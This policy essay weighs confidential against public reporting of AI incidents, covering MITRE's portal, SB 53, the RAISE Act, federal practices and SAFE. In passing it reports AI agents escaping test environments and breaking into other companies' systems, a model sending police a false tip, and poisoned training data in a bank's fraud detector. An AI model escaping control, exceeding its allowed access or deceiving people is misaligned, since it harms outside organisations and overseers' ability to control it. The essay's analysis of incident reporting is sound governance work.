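The Act's coverage is even more doubtful for accidents with no attacker. The U.S. Code (2024) defines an incident as something that jeopardizes information or an information system "without lawful authority". Suppose a hospital employee installs a routine update, and the hospital's AI system starts giving seriously ill patients low priority. The employee had authority to install it and nobody broke in, so a report would probably fall outside the Act. If the update let any user read other patients' records, the hospital could describe that as a security vulnerability, which the Act covers even if nobody has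 exploited it.

An AI agent that breaks into another company's system without being told to is a less clear case. The access is unauthorized, but the law refers to an unauthorized "effort" to harm a system's security, and a court might have to decide whether an agent's unplanned action counts as an effort.

Even when the Act applies, it doesn't remove every risk. CISA's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024) explains that the Act can permit sharing without giving protection from liability. The bank's customers could still sue over the fraud itself, and the Act leaves existing contracts in place. If the bank had agreed to keep details of a software supplier's product secret, it would need the supplier's consent before including them in a report to MITRE.

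## Should reports of AI incidents be confidential or public?

Researchers were urging AI companies to share incident reports well before MITRE built the portal. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended that AI developers share more information about incidents, including through collaborative channels. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield et al., 2021) explained why developers were reluctant to do so. Each would gain if all of them shared, but the first to share damages its own reputation and can't trust competitors to follow. The paper suggested that developers could disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party until regulators require sharing.

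MITRE's initiative resembles that suggestion, except that reporters have to tell MITRE who they are. Avin and colleagues also wanted the third party to run a secure, accessible portal and to be open about how it collects and anonymizes information. MITRE has the portal but hasn't explained how it anonymizes reports.

The idea has gained support since then. For *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible improvements to AI security. They put information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The ranking is informed opinion and doesn't show that sharing prevents attacks. Some authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though their disclosed conflicts of interest mainly concern other recommendations, such as audits and red-teaming.

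Confidentiality also keeps details away from attackers, which matters most when nobody can fix the flaw. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who points out that there is no patch to issue when a model uses access it shouldn't have reached. A published account of such a failure could therefore help attackers for as long as the model stays in use.

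Companies may also write more honestly when their reports are confidential. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that these details could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects its report to become public has good reason to leave them out.

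### The case for publicity

Suppose the false records in the bank's fraud detector let criminals empty 300 customers' accounts. The bank reports this to MITRE, and other banks in the trusted community check their own training data. But the 300 customers may never learn why the bank missed the fraud, and a small credit union outside the community gets no warning. Researchers can't add the case to their counts, and a regulator can't tell how many similar incidents have happened this year.

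Nor can any of these people check what the bank wrote, for instance whether it blamed a supplier for its own mistake.

The early proposals for incident sharing aimed to do more than warn other companies. Brundage and colleagues wanted it to improve society's understanding of how AI systems can misbehave, and Avin and colleagues wanted the public to be able to judge which developers deserve trust. A closed exchange can make its members safer without achieving either goal, because the public never learns which companies had incidents or how they responded.

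### What public databases miss

The AI Incident Database is the obvious public alternative. Anyone can search it, follow an entry to its sources and point out errors. Its founders intended to combine public sources with reports from developers, but it still relies mostly on the press, so it misses incidents that never become news.

This probably affects attacks more than accidents. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes an analysis of 169 incidents that the media reported between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. That may partly be because victims can hide attacks more easily than accidents. Passers-by notice when a driverless car crashes, whereas a bank with tampered training data may be the only organization that knows. The analysis also predates the spread of chatbots and AI agents, so the figure is weak evidence of the proportion today.

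A public database and a confidential store would therefore collect different incidents. If MITRE opened its store to everyone, companies that want to keep their incidents private might stop reporting them, and the store would lose those incidents.

### What publicity achieved in 2026

In the past six months, three AI companies have publicly acknowledged security incidents involving their models. In the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a technical report and allowed a third-party investigation. Anthropic published a report on similar incidents involving its own models. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test.

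Publicity about OpenAI's case seems to have made other companies look for the same problem. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that, after the case, developers quickly identified incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A confidential warning might have had the same effect if it had reached the right companies, but MITRE's trusted community may not include the largest developers.

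The disclosures also prompted political responses, which could hardly have happened if only a closed group had known about the incidents. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a state AI safety law that it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

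Disclosing incidents brought the companies scrutiny and criticism. The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident insufficient and began looking into the case. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Philadelphia police criticized Anthropic after one of its models sent them a false tip in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

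However, much of this criticism was about slow or incomplete disclosure. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about its three cases, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The commercial damage also doesn't seem to have been crippling. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, the same month it disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department.

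This offers a bank limited reassurance. In the break-ins, the AI company's own model broke into another organization, which could have disclosed the incident itself. The AI companies may also face less criminal risk than one would expect. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional unauthorized access, which is difficult to establish when an agent acted on its own. The bank is the victim of its incident and may be the only party that knows about it. It has much more to lose by publishing, and less reason to expect that someone else will.

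### Who sees a mandatory report

Mandatory reports aren't necessarily public. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15-day reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. From 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information, which is roughly what MITRE's proposed dashboards would give the trusted community.

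New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that a new unit in the Department of Financial Services would oversee developers and issue annual reports. In both states, officials see reports first, and most people will have to rely on what those officials publish.

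California and New York may not have many incidents to publish. Most incidents covered by California's SB 53 involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the law's threshold. In Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls its failure to cover the hack a mistake. New York uses essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met it. California's first annual report could therefore list no incidents for a year in which several companies publicly admitted to them.

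These laws also leave out most of the organizations that MITRE wants to hear from, because a bank or hospital that uses an AI system isn't a frontier developer. Someone running a freely available model on their own computer isn't one either. Matias and Zhang point to research from June 2026 in which such models powered a self-spreading worm. The victim may be the only one able to report that kind of attack, so a portal open to anyone has an advantage over a law aimed at developers.

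A federal rule could eventually cover the bank. It would require companies in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, but it was still awaiting White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

### What the federal practices ask

In October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate advanced AI agents (the administration's term is "super intelligence"). The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. These are separate steps, so a private report to the government wouldn't replace a warning to the victim or a public account.

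MITRE isn't a government agency, its scheme offers no way to make a report public, and it has published no commitment to tell an outside organization that a report concerns it. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach only to MITRE, Australia might have waited even longer to find out.

The practices concern what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Anthropic's visa applications would probably qualify. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, so the bank's tampered training data would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. MITRE invites reports of both kinds of incident. The agencies define near misses separately, and Hoefer writes that the guidance creates channels for sharing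 these with the government too.

The White House has taken a firmer tone than the agencies. Its AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force also put a Defense Department official in charge of designing a process. But no federal law clearly requires such reports. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from early November, still lists incident information sharing as an area for future work.

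### Designs that combine the two

A company can give different people different details of an incident at different times. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that the purpose of a report should determine its deadline and contents. A victim needs specifics within hours. If a bank is attacked, other banks need the technical details but not its name. A researcher counting attacks needs only a total and a few categories, and could wait a year for them.

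One design keeps the original reports confidential but publishes summaries. NASA does this by posting its anonymized aviation reports online. If MITRE had enough reports, it could publish quarterly totals by type of attack with little risk to reporters. It could also turn some reports into ATLAS case studies, with the reporters' consent.

Another approach combines mandatory reports to government with voluntary sharing between companies. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require AI providers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency could coordinate an emergency response. GovAI would add reports of near misses, independent investigations of serious cases, and trials of safe harbors, which protect companies that report early and candidly. It also wants developers to share lessons across the industry.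 Neither the state laws nor the EU's rules reliably achieve this.

But the two channels can interfere with each other. Suppose a developer warns a competitor about something odd in its logs before anyone knows how serious it is. If that conversation starts a 72-hour legal deadline for reporting, the developer's lawyers will tell staff to stop having such conversations. The Frontier Model Forum raised this problem at a NIST workshop in May. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) advises against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The advice about deadlines is harder to accept after the Medicare breach, where OpenAI concluded that it should have shared what it knew before finishing its investigation.

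The third design delays publication, as CVE does with software flaws. An AI incident may have no fix to wait for, so someone would need to set a date in advance, such as two years after the report. This would protect a company when publicity would do the most damage and still let outsiders check the facts later. Some companies would stay silent rather than accept even delayed publication, but MITRE could let reporters choose.

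### The Frontier Model Forum, SAFE and MITRE's reach

Like MITRE, the Frontier Model Forum offers confidentiality, through a reporting channel for AI developers. On August 4, 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an NVIDIA initiative with more than 120 technology organizations, proposed another confidential channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE).

| | MITRE's initiative | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE |
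|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Launched in 2024 | Operating | Proposed |
| **Who can contribute** | Anyone | Member companies | Not yet settled |
| **What they share** | Attacks and accidents | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Security incidents and near misses |
| **Who controls it** | MITRE | Member companies | An independent body, under the draft |

The Frontier Model Forum includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which MITRE's project lacked. They founded the Forum with Microsoft in 2023. The Forum lists three kinds of information for members to share, and incidents aren't one of them, so members might share the weakness behind a break-in without describing the break-in. A bank that uses their models can't join, and the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

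SAFE would compete with MITRE more directly. Under its draft principles, reporting would be confidential, affected organizations would get timely notice, and no single vendor could control the findings. Where appropriate, it could publish tests, detection rules and guidance for everyone to use. This would make it one of the designs that combine private reports with public lessons. In August its backers were still asking the wider community to help write the guidelines.

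Almost two years after MITRE's portal opened, the Linux Foundation, which helped announce SAFE, said there was "no broadly adopted community framework" for confidentially sharing AI operational failures and turning the lessons into guidance. This is a bad sign for MITRE's reach, since technology companies would be natural users of the portal, yet more than 120 organizations were backing a plan to build something else.

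This is weak evidence, however. People proposing a new exchange have a reason to play down existing ones, and the foundation didn't publish a survey of companies. Its claim could also be true even if some companies use MITRE's scheme. "Operational failures" suggests agents and models going wrong, while most outsiders think of the portal as a place to report attacks. A small group of banks and security firms could be using the portal regularly without anyone calling it broadly adopted.
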